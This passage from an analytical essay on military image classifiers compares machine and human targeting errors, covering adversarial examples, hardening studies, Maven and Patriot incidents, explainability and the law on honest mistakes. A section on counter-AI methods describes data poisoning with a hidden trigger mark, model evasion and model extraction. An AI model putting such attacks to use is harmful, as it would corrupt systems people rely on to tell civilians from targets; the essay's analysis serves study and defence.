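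Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people truly recognised most of the pictures, or could have named the objects without a list of labels. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier cannot make this distinction, because it must pick one of its labels, and "bagel" may well be the best one for a round golden blob.

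This defence of the classifier is good, but it covers only some of the pictures. A person forced to label the blob might also answer "bagel", and that would make the error humanlike, since the comparison requires giving people and machines the same task. On at least three-quarters of the patterns, however, the label people chose most often from the 48 was not the machine's. Picking the best match also does not easily explain the machine's high confidence, since people's answers to most patterns were spread over many labels.

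A forced choice is the wrong comparison for target identification, because an analyst is allowed to answer "I can't tell". If a classifier labels a meaningless pattern "launcher", an analyst would not make the same error in practice, even if they could pick "launcher" from a list of four.

### The limits of the eye

Zhou and Firestone did not test the best-known kind of alteration, thousands of tiny changes spread across a picture. In the standard example, such changes make a network label a panda "gibbon". They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon there, but argued that the reason may have little to do with how people recognise animals. Human eyes have limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast, while a network usually receives the exact pixel values. Some published changes are too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor. A person then sees the original panda, so we learn nothing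 about their concept of a gibbon.

Some evidence supports this argument. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the eye-like layer from their networks, a picture of a cat altered towards "dog" looked less like a dog, though they checked this only informally, on one picture. Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring makes a classifier's errors more humanlike.

The argument explains less about alterations that people can see. Dujmović and colleagues point out that a single method produced some patterns that people could interpret and others that they could not. It would be odd if the network had relied on invisible detail only in the second kind. Networks also fail after plainly visible changes, such as when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle. Eyesight may not fully explain even the panda example, since Elsayed and colleagues note that people find no meaningful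 structure in the alteration when it is magnified. The two-step alterations in the 2023 experiments also affected people slightly, so the eye does not filter out all small changes.

An error that people don't make is alien whether they avoid it because of their eyesight or their concepts, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a classifier errs because it receives detail that people cannot see, engineers can blur or coarsen its input. That would not help a classifier that mistakes an orange curve for a volcano, since people can see the curve too.

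### Whether hardening makes errors humanlike

Engineers usually make a classifier harder to fool through adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches within the permitted radius for the change that most increases the penalty for a wrong answer, then adjusts the network to label the changed picture correctly. After many rounds, small changes that leave the object obvious to a person should no longer alter the label. The changes that still fool the classifier might also affect people.

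In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the errors that remained after unusually thorough hardening. Their best network correctly labelled 73.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures after they attacked it with changes of up to 8 steps, then a record. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered pictures it got wrong, and the people also labelled the unaltered versions.

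People were 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The researchers called a picture invalid if it no longer clearly showed its original subject, which they judged by whether fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. Of the 727 invalid pictures, 39% led most of the raters to give the same wrong label as the network, and the rest were just unclear.

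So the network and at least two of the three people made the same error on about 280 pictures, or 11% of the network's failures under attack. The three people gave the original label about 64% of the time on average, so most of the failures were still alien. These figures are a rough guide at best, because there were only three people and they were too close to the project.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid pictures from the benchmark, because a network should not be penalised for labelling a picture a dog when people now see a dog in it too. That is sensible for scoring networks, but in target identification the right answer depends on what the object is. If someone disguises a lorry so well that both the analyst and the classifier identify it as a launcher, both are wrong.

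The study did not test an unhardened network in the same way, but other work suggests that hardening made the difference. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that hardened networks can be used to find small changes that strongly shift what people think a picture shows. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, that study found that changes made against a hardened network fooled people more easily than changes made against an ordinary one, and that extra time did not always help people.

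Two other papers offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that image changes that fooled one robust system "not infrequently" affected human perception similarly, but this was an informal observation. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) studies models that predict brain activity from pictures. Hardened versions of these models responded to tiny changes in ways that matched what particular brain regions are known to respond to strongly, such as faces, but the study had not yet tested the changed pictures on people.

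### Pictures that split hardened networks

All of these changes stay close to real photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked further afield. They took four hardened networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator produced candidates, and the search favoured those with the highest value of

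*p*₁(A) × *p*₂(B),

where *p*₁(A) is the probability one network gives to label A and *p*₂(B) is the probability the other gives to label B. If the first network gives "military plane" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.9, the picture scores 0.81. If both are 90% sure of "military plane", the second can give "race car" at most 0.1 and the score is no higher than 0.09.

This produced 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of labels. Sixty people each labelled 168 pictures, choosing between the two networks' labels with no time limit, and each picture received ten answers. The majority answer of the other nine viewers matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people interpreted the pictures fairly consistently. Predictions based on the networks' labels matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about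 as often as a coin toss would.

That result is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the design forced their average score to be 50%. On every picture the two networks gave opposite answers and the person had to side with one of them, so whenever one network matched the person, the other did not. The four networks' scores do average 50%, but one network could still have stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. If a real network had matched people 86% of the time against each of its three rivals, each rival would have scored 14% against it and, if the three had split evenly among themselves, 38% overall. None of the real networks came close to the simulated scores, even on pictures that all ten people labelled alike.

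In the experiment, none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. This provides little evidence about how far hardened networks in general are from people, because the method would have given an average of 50% for any four networks, however humanlike.

The researchers therefore tested 17 other hardened networks on the same pictures. They had not used these networks to make or select the pictures, so the networks' average was not forced to be 50%. The networks matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points, give or take about two. After correcting for chance, agreement was 35% between a network and a person and 63% between two people. The 17 networks matched one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they matched people.

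This is much stronger evidence that hardened networks still sort images into categories differently from people, although the comparison was not quite even. The pictures had been selected because similarly trained networks disagreed about them, and some of the weaknesses they exposed probably carried over to the 17, but nobody had searched for pictures that people would disagree about. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses too, which researchers could find only by targeting one person at a time.

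The experiment included no unhardened networks, so it does not show that hardening fails to help either. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte on small, simple images, in which people tended to side with a hardened network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Hardening may therefore bring a classifier's judgments closer to people's but still leave them well outside the range in which people disagree with one another.

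The evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues is compatible with this. Adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only within a small radius of its training pictures. Inside that radius, it removes many of the errors caused by changes that mean nothing to people, so a larger share of the remaining errors should be ones that people make too. The lack of direct control outside the radius fits the finding that hardened networks' perceptual manifolds remain far larger than the range of real photographs. A decoy or a damaged vehicle can easily look different enough to fall outside the radius.

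Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the robustness of the 17 classifiers and their agreement with people. If hardening reliably made classifiers more humanlike, the most robust ones should have matched people best. But all 17 were already among the most robust networks available, and a trend is harder to detect in such a small, similar group.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 vision models against attacks of three strengths and compared their robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to activity in primate brains. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% of the variation in robustness at the weakest attack, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27, and had no significant link with robustness at the other two. Similarity to brain activity explained up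 to 13%. On many of the behavioural benchmarks, models that behaved more like people tended to be easier to fool with the stronger attacks.

Even the strongest of these attacks changed colour values by only one step, far less than in the usual test, because the researchers wanted a wide spread of scores. Results also differed greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Several of the best predictors of robustness tested how models respond to texture, or whether they rely on an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. A buyer who wants a classifier that makes humanlike errors would therefore learn little from robustness scores, and would have to compare the classifier's answers with people's on the kind of images it will be used for.

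## Whether machine errors are harder to anticipate

Danks thinks machine errors are unusually hard to anticipate, and Schneier and Sanders describe them as seemingly random. A full version of the argument needs three premises:

1. People foresee other people's errors by imagining themselves in the same position.
2. This fails for a classifier, which may depend on features that nobody picturing the scene would think of.
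3. Testing cannot fill the gap, because in war an enemy chooses the inputs and can choose ones that no tester tried.

### Imagining someone else's mistake

Imagination is a good guide to errors caused by how an object looks. An officer who sees a lorry in fog can tell that an analyst might mistake it for a launcher, because the officer is tempted to make the same mistake. In support of this, Xu and colleagues found that people shown moderately distorted pictures often misidentified the same ones and chose the same wrong label.

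Imagination is a poorer guide to context-driven errors. The crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. To foresee such an error, a planner has to imagine the particular false report that the crew will hear, and almost any report could be false. The planner then has to imagine believing it, which is difficult for someone who knows that it is wrong.

People also struggle to foresee such errors in themselves, because a belief they recognised as false would no longer mislead them. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many listeners are baffled because they have assumed that the surgeon is a man, and they notice the assumption only when they hear that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

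Planners can foresee the conditions that make context-driven errors likely, such as a recent warning, very little time and several reports that all come from one person. Knowing these conditions is useful for training crews, but planners can't use them to predict which aircraft a crew will misidentify.

### Errors that follow from training

In the 2025 preprint *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, the computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann argues that errors which look senseless to people are predictable from the way a model works. His main example is a changed version of the surgeon riddle that states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A language model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men.

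No attentive person would give that answer, but its cause is easy to see. The usual riddle is common on the web, so the model's training text contained many versions of it, nearly all with the answer "mother". A question that closely resembles the riddle therefore produces the same answer, even when one changed clause makes it wrong.

Stadelmann illustrates the general principle with a program that has to learn the curve *y* = *x*² from 11 slightly inaccurate points. The fitted curve stays near the true one where the points are close together. Between two points that are far apart, no data constrain the curve, so it may be badly wrong, but it still gives a value there just as it does elsewhere. Errors should therefore be more common where training examples were sparse. They should also be more common where a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer, as in the surgeon example.

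A single exchange, explained afterwards, is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The five-legged pumas are better evidence, because Vo and colleagues made such pictures expecting models to describe the usual version. They correctly predicted both what kind of input would cause errors and what the wrong answer would be.

Anticipating errors this way depends on knowing what was in the training data, which a military user may not. Some patterns in the data are also invisible to people. Nobody looking at a photograph of a football match would guess that traces of file compression could affect its label. People also have only limited success at guessing how machines will label strange pictures.

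Stadelmann also concedes that it is "difficult to predict technically" whether a particular result is wrong. He gives the example of a program that inspects large items in up to 30 separate images and labels each image correctly 95% of the time. The chance of at least one error per item is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%.

He concludes that users should expect a wrong result every time. That goes a little too far, since about a fifth of items would have no errors, and more would if the errors clustered on a few difficult items. But the calculation does show that an inspector who knows the error rate can be fairly sure an item has a mislabelled image without knowing which of the 30 it is.

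### Testing before the enemy does

A classifier is much easier to test than a crew. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out, in a longer version of the same paper, that nearly all deployed systems stop learning after training. A tester can therefore run an unchanged classifier on a million images, then again with one detail altered, such as the snow behind a vehicle. A crew learns from the first exercise and gets tired during the second, so no two runs are the same.

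Measuring rare errors takes many tests. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A crew with an error rate of 26% would still complete ten exercises without a misidentification about one time in 20, so ten exercises without an error rule out very little. A classifier with an error rate of about three in a million would have the same chance of making no errors on a million images.

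That assurance covers only the kinds of input the testers used. A classifier could have an error rate of three in a million on ordinary photographs of bombers and still fail on every bomber with tyres on its wings. Testers can look for such weaknesses by trying disguises, and a program can try thousands in a night, but the testers may never think of the one the enemy uses.

An enemy also chooses what a human crew sees and hears, using feints, dummies and false radio traffic as armies always have. Nobody can try a thousand deceptions on the same crew to find the ones that work. Forces have also long depended on equipment that an enemy is trying to defeat. RAND compares military AI with the radio and radar of the Second World War, when each new device led to countermeasures and then to newer devices, in what it calls a cat-and-mouse game. The third premise is correct that testing leaves a gap,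 but the gap is at least as wide for people.

Repeatability also helps an enemy who gets hold of a copy of the classifier, because the enemy can run the same million tests and keep the disguises that work. A disguise that fools one copy under given conditions will fool every identical copy under those conditions, whereas human crews may not all fall for the same ruse.

### What the enemy can foresee

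Whether an error can be anticipated therefore depends on who is doing the anticipating. The user needs to know when to distrust a label, and the enemy needs to know how to produce a wrong one. Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has studied the methods an enemy might use against AI that reads satellite images. He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, names four:

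- Data poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns errors, which may include one that the attacker can trigger later.
- Model evasion: the attacker changes the object or its picture when the classifier is in use.
- Data inference: the attacker works out what was in the training data, for example where the images came from, and so which terrain may be missing.
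- Model extraction: the attacker sends the classifier many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy.

Data inference and model extraction do not themselves cause errors, but they help an enemy predict errors that the user has not found. *The emerging AI battlespace*, a May 2026 analysis by He in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on research into all four methods, including physical attacks on programs that find objects in aerial images.

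Poisoning, which means tampering with a classifier's training, gives the enemy the greatest advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* distinguishes poisoning from attacks on a finished system and likens the latter to camouflage. Camouflage can at least be seen once the enemy uses it. If someone has trained a classifier to label any launcher with a certain mark on its roof as a lorry, ordinary tests will find nothing wrong, because none of the test launchers has the mark.

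| Error | Can the user foresee it? | Can the enemy foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on deserts fails in jungle | Yes, if the user knows the training data | Only if it learns about the training data |
| A classifier fails on an unfamiliar disguise | That disguises will cause errors, but not which ones | Partly, and better with a copy to test |
| A classifier responds to a planted mark | Hardly at all | Yes |
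| A commander believes a feint | Only in general terms | Often, if it knows what the commander expects |
| A crew takes an airliner for a fighter | Only in general terms | No |

The feint shows that an enemy can sometimes foresee a human error better than the person who will make it. The enemy plans around something the commander already believes and has no reason to question.

The enemy, too, can only partly predict a classifier's errors. It may not know which classifier the other side uses, or whether engineers have replaced it. It must also fool the classifier in more than one picture, because satellites photograph the same place at different times and in different light. *Adversarial examples in remote sensing* (2018) examined attacks on classifiers that receive several views of one location, but its experiments were "purely digital", so the attackers did not have to build anything that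 would work outdoors.

### Tyres on bombers

The tyres that Russia put on its bombers may be a real example of an error that the enemy foresaw and the weapon's user did not. They appeared on Tu-95s and Tu-160s at the Engels-2 air base in the autumn of 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks there. At about the same time, Ukraine was reported to be using a version of its Neptune missile with an infrared imaging seeker against targets on land. The War Zone argued then that the tyres were probably meant to confuse such seekers, while others thought they might give some physical protection against drones.

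Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of what troubles computer vision models in general. The War Zone presented her remark in 2024 as official confirmation of its view, but its report describes no trial or missed strike, and Moore did not say that any particular missile seeker had failed. A model that fails on ordinary photographs might do better or worse on infrared images, in which tyres look different. The tyres plausibly confuse some classifiers, but their effect on the weapons that threatened these bombers remains unproven.

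The tyres are cheap, so Russia did not need to know that they would work. Even a small chance of saving a bomber would make them worthwhile. An enemy can therefore exploit a classifier's errors by trying cheap countermeasures, even if it cannot anticipate the errors accurately.

Anyone could have expected some form of disguise, and people who build and use these systems plan for it. A Ukrainian weapons maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". That is a correct and useful forecast of when the machine will err, but no one could have used it to predict the use of tyres.

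### Failures in new surroundings

Many machine errors involve no enemy deception. The best-known case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Maven* now also refers to the Maven Smart System, a larger targeting platform that combines such detections with other intelligence.

Project Maven's early results were uneven. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report of about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may describe different software, but both could be true of the same program. If a program finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a scene but also marks 120 other objects as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles,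 yet 60% of its detections are wrong. An operator who knew only the first figure would expect far fewer false alarms than the program produced.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the most widely quoted comparison with people, from 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures show that Maven erred more often, but they do not measure how hard its errors were to foresee. The summary also says that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell in other surroundings, which is more relevant to that question.

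Newer reporting suggests how far accuracy could fall. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Afghan figure probably predates the American withdrawal in 2021, so neither number is a guide to present performance. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but this refers to the whole platform, and CSIS gives no accuracy figure for its recognition software.

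Someone who knew the training images came mostly from deserts could have predicted the models would do worse in jungle or snow, as Stadelmann's principle implies. Predicting a drop from 70% to 30% would have been much harder without a test. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine when Russia invaded in 2022. The American team had to collect new satellite images and have the models retrained overnight. The team had not prepared for those conditions, although Ukraine's snow and Russia's tanks were well known.

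The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of the test. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence remained at about 90%.

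An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected 10 errors in every 100 labels but got about 75. The earlier finding that a classifier's probabilities can help to flag its errors came from pet pictures much like the training data, and it may not hold when the sensor changes. Simpson's account omits the size of the test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so we can't tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy.

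Still, an engineer who knew the training data could have anticipated this error, though an operator looking only at the confidence score could not. Simpson introduced the result with "What a surprise", apparently in irony, and blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. Shaya's radar tests later showed a similar failure after a change of angle.

### Whether users learn where a machine errs

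An operator who works with a classifier for months might learn its weak points without knowing anything about its training. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model of the machine's errors. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how people form one. Participants in a simulated factory decided whether to accept a program's judgment that an object was or wasn't defective, and learned from the results when the program tended to be wrong.

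People did better when a simple rule described the errors, when the program erred every time the rule applied, and when the objects had fewer features to track. An operator could learn the rule "it fails in snow" but not "it fails when certain faint patterns outweigh others," because the operator cannot see the patterns. People can therefore learn to anticipate alien errors, as long as something visible goes with them. But the factory was far simpler than a battlefield, and participants found out immediately whether they had been right, while an analyst may never find out.

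Soldiers have learned some of these rules in practice. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed Maven's algorithms getting worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved the algorithms for different conditions. This is an anecdote from interviews, with no count of the errors the soldiers missed, but it shows that users can find a pattern in a machine's errors by watching it work.

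Machine errors should be easier to anticipate when the task is narrow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes Luke Cropsey, an officer responsible for the service's "battle network" programmes, as saying that people can keep "a fairly good intuition" of what the results of narrow uses should look like. An operator who knows roughly how many aircraft a base holds will notice if a program reports three times as many, but has no such check on a program that searches a whole country for anything unusual.

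Improving a classifier can also make its users worse at anticipating its errors. Bansal and colleagues found in a companion study that an update that made a program more accurate could make the person and program perform worse together, if the new version failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles, and the team supporting Ukraine sometimes had new models overnight. Operators who had learned that a model failed in snow might keep rejecting its labels there after an update had made them correct, and trust it in conditions where the new version had become less reliable.

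## Whether machine errors are harder to explain

After an attack on the wrong target, people want different explanations depending on their role. Engineers want to know how to repair the system, investigators want to judge who, if anyone, was responsible, and commanders who are still fighting want to know whether to keep relying on the classifier.

An explanation can give reasons or causes. Reasons are what a person believed and wanted, and they make an act understandable from that person's point of view. For example, Rogers fired because he believed a fighter was attacking his ship. A cause is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, such as a group of pixels that raised the score for "launcher". Human errors usually have both, but a plain image classifier has no beliefs, so its errors have only causes.

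| Purpose | What the inquiry must find out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | What to change so that the error stops | Causes |
| Responsibility | What people believed, and whether they had good grounds | Reasons, and enough causes to link their acts to the harm |
| Future reliance | When the error will recur, and how often | Causes, or a long record of errors |

Knowing people's reasons for an error does little to prevent another. A navy that knows only that its crew believed an aircraft was an F-14 cannot prevent the same mistake. If it also knows that the receiver kept monitoring an airfield after the operator had selected an aircraft, it can redesign the receiver. A commander may not need any explanation to decide when to use a classifier. If it errs on 2% of pictures in clear weather and 40% in snow, those error rates are enough. Knowing the cause helps when conditions change,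 since someone who knows that the classifier associates white ground with launchers can also expect trouble on a salt flat.

The classifier's lack of reasons therefore matters mainly for judging responsibility, and that judgment depends on the reasons of the people who built, approved or trusted it.

### Testimony and replay

Investigators can ask people why they acted, but a sincere answer may be wrong, as when members of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft descending, which the ship's tapes contradict. Investigators also can't repeat the event with one detail changed, because the crew now knows how it ended. With a classifier, they can run the same picture through the same program, get the same label, and then vary the picture as often as they like.

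Investigators can replay a classifier's error only if someone has kept the picture exactly as the classifier received it, after any cropping or compression, and the version of the program in use that day. That version may be hard to recover if a team replaces its models overnight. A replay also reconstructs only the machine's part. To learn why an operator accepted the label, investigators still depend on a record of what was on the screen and on the operator's memory.

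Some programs explain their answers in words, but those explanations are also output and need checking. The language model that failed the altered surgeon riddle added a remark that fit the original riddle but was irrelevant to the altered one.

### Which parts of the picture mattered

An attribution map gives each part of a picture a number for how much that part contributed to the classifier's score, usually shown as a colour over the picture. Li and colleagues used an attribution method that restores the parts of a blanked-out radar image one at a time.

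An invented example shows how this works and how it can mislead. A classifier gives a photograph of a lorry on snow a score of 0.9 for "launcher". Investigators remove the vehicle, the snow or both. They replace the snow they remove with black in one trial and with bare earth in another.

| What remains in the picture | Score, with black for missing snow | Score, with earth for missing snow |
|---|---|---|
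| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vehicle only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Snow only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the trial with black, restoring the snow raises the score by 0.4 if it is restored first and by 0.6 if it is restored last, an average of 0.5. The vehicle's average is 0.3, so the snow seems to be the main cause. In the trial with earth, the snow's average falls to 0.35 and the vehicle's rises to 0.45, so the vehicle seems to be the main cause, even though the classifier and photograph are the same. A vehicle surrounded by black is an off-manifold input (one unlike real photographs), and its score may mean little. The shares that Li and colleagues measured could likewise depend partly on how they blanked out the image.

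A map also shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature in that part did. If the map highlights the vehicle, an engineer may feel reassured, even though the classifier may be responding to a faint pattern in the paint that no person can see.

Correctly attributing errors to a cause, such as the image background, may not help engineers much when they try to fix them. In Shaya's radar tests, cropping out much of the ground recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost in new scenes.

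### What would have changed the label

A counterfactual test is more direct, because investigators change only one thing in a picture, such as the snow. If the label switches from "launcher" to "lorry", the label depended on the snow in that picture. Repeating the test on many pictures will show how general the problem is.

They can also have a program search for the smallest change that switches the label, which is the same search an attacker runs. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. The program may therefore return a scattering of dots too faint to notice. The label would have been "lorry" with those dots added, but no engineer or judge would learn anything from knowing this. Browne and Swift argue that the two differ in meaning, because "if there had been no snow" refers to something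 people understand, unlike a list of pixel values.

Limiting the search to changes that people can name solves that problem, but the search may then miss the real cause. If a trace of file compression caused the error, for example, investigators could alter the snow, the paint and the camera angle in turn, and the label would stay "launcher".

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Stojnić and colleagues showed that networks use compression traces, but only because they already suspected it and built training sets to test the idea. Vo and colleagues could barely tell from a model's internal state whether it lacked a fact or had failed to retrieve one. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that military models are partly opaque and that people may not be able to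 interpret or audit the basis of the models' decisions with high confidence. This fits the other results, though it is a policy argument and not a new experiment. Investigators can test a suspected cause much better on a classifier than on a crew, but they are worse placed when nobody suspected the cause.

### Patterns that the processing creates

Investigators may isolate a pattern that raised the score, yet nobody may be able to see what it has to do with launchers. Early critics of neural networks took such patterns for noise, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argued that they occur in ordinary photographs and predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) called for a theory of a third possibility, that some of these patterns are artefacts.

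Buckner uses "artefact" to mean a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. This happens every time, so it isn't noise, but a listener who concludes that the horn itself has changed is wrong. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

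His closest parallel from mathematics is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together, and where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but misstates the signal's height there. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help someone timing the beats but seriously mislead someone measuring voltage to set a pacemaker. Whether a pattern counts as an error can therefore depend on what people use it for.

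On any of these accounts, it is still a mistake to label a lorry "launcher", because the label is false. The accounts differ over where the mistake arose, and so over the remedy:

- If the pattern is noise, the classifier detected nothing useful, and engineers should train it to ignore the pattern.
- If the pattern really goes with launchers, the classifier detected something true and gave it too much weight. Engineers might keep the pattern but require other evidence as well.
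- If the pattern is an artefact, the classifier's own processing helped to create it, much as a lens creates a flare. Engineers should find the step responsible.

The last remedy has worked elsewhere. Some early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures, and researchers reduced the pattern after tracing it to a setting in one operation. Buckner does not trace any adversarial example in the same way, and he presents artefacts as a possibility, perhaps a likely one. He also warns against dismissing every pattern that people cannot see. Many animals, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss.

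Buckner suggests separating artefacts from real patterns by applying many different machine learning methods to the same data. A pattern that turns up under all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Altered pictures often fool several networks, but this doesn't prove that the patterns are real, because networks of similar design could share an artefact, just as most cameras produce lens flare. Buckner acknowledges that testers don't yet know which design choices to vary.

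He adds that an explanation can be precise, accurate and reliable under changed conditions without giving anyone a feeling of understanding. An engineer or a commander could often work with it, but it would be less useful to a court, which has to ask what a person could have known and understood at the time.

### A machine error with written rules

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), clearly explains the machine's part in the error.

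The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. When the Tornado began descending towards its base, its flight profile met these criteria, and it did not answer the signal. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide.

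The inquiry could say what would have prevented the error, in terms that people can understand and act on. An encrypted reply from the aircraft would have stopped the computer from classifying it as a missile. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. The inquiry also thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

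The Patriot's rules were easy to examine because they referred to flight profiles and identification replies, which investigators could compare with the aircraft's flight and the missiles Iraq was known to have. Written rules alone would not have been enough, since a neural network's weights are also recorded but can be hard to interpret. The Patriot's error may not have been alien, because a person applying the same broad criteria to the same radar track would also have called it a missile.

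Other parts of the accident were harder to explain. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning, but could not confirm how it failed. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Training had taught the battery's crew to trust the system and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

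Tracing the causes of the error did not make the crew that fired culpable. They fired because of a symbol they had been trained to believe. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attackers from targeting civilians and requires them to take all feasible precautions, including checking what a target is. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, uses the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's definition of an honest and reasonable mistake, in which an attacker takes all feasible precautions to verify a target and honestly believes it is military, but it turns out to be civilian.

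What is feasible depends on the time and information available. The United Kingdom officially holds that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the presumption does not override the duty to protect troops. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the wider standard of the "reasonable commander" as relatively subjective, leaving those who apply it considerable room for judgement.

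Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaches the law. Some hold that a state is in breach whenever its forces direct an attack at civilians, whatever they believed. Others hold that "directing" an attack at civilians implies intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. Pacholska finds the second view defensible but calls the support for it modest.

Criminal responsibility is a separate question, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find that several international courts have accepted recklessness as enough, though not consistently. Under that standard, some strikes that governments call mistakes could be crimes. By contrast, a commenter on the Opinio Juris post *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) argued that even an unreasonable mistake rules out a crime that depends on what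 the accused actually believed. On that view, a commander who sincerely trusted a very unreliable classifier would not be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians.

A classifier might label a lorry "launcher" when no reasonable person looking at the picture would agree, and a commander might attack because of the label. The test of reasonableness applies to the commander's belief and the checks behind it, so the absurdity of the machine's error does not by itself make the commander's mistake unreasonable. Similarly, a navigator may reasonably follow a compass that a hidden magnet has disturbed.

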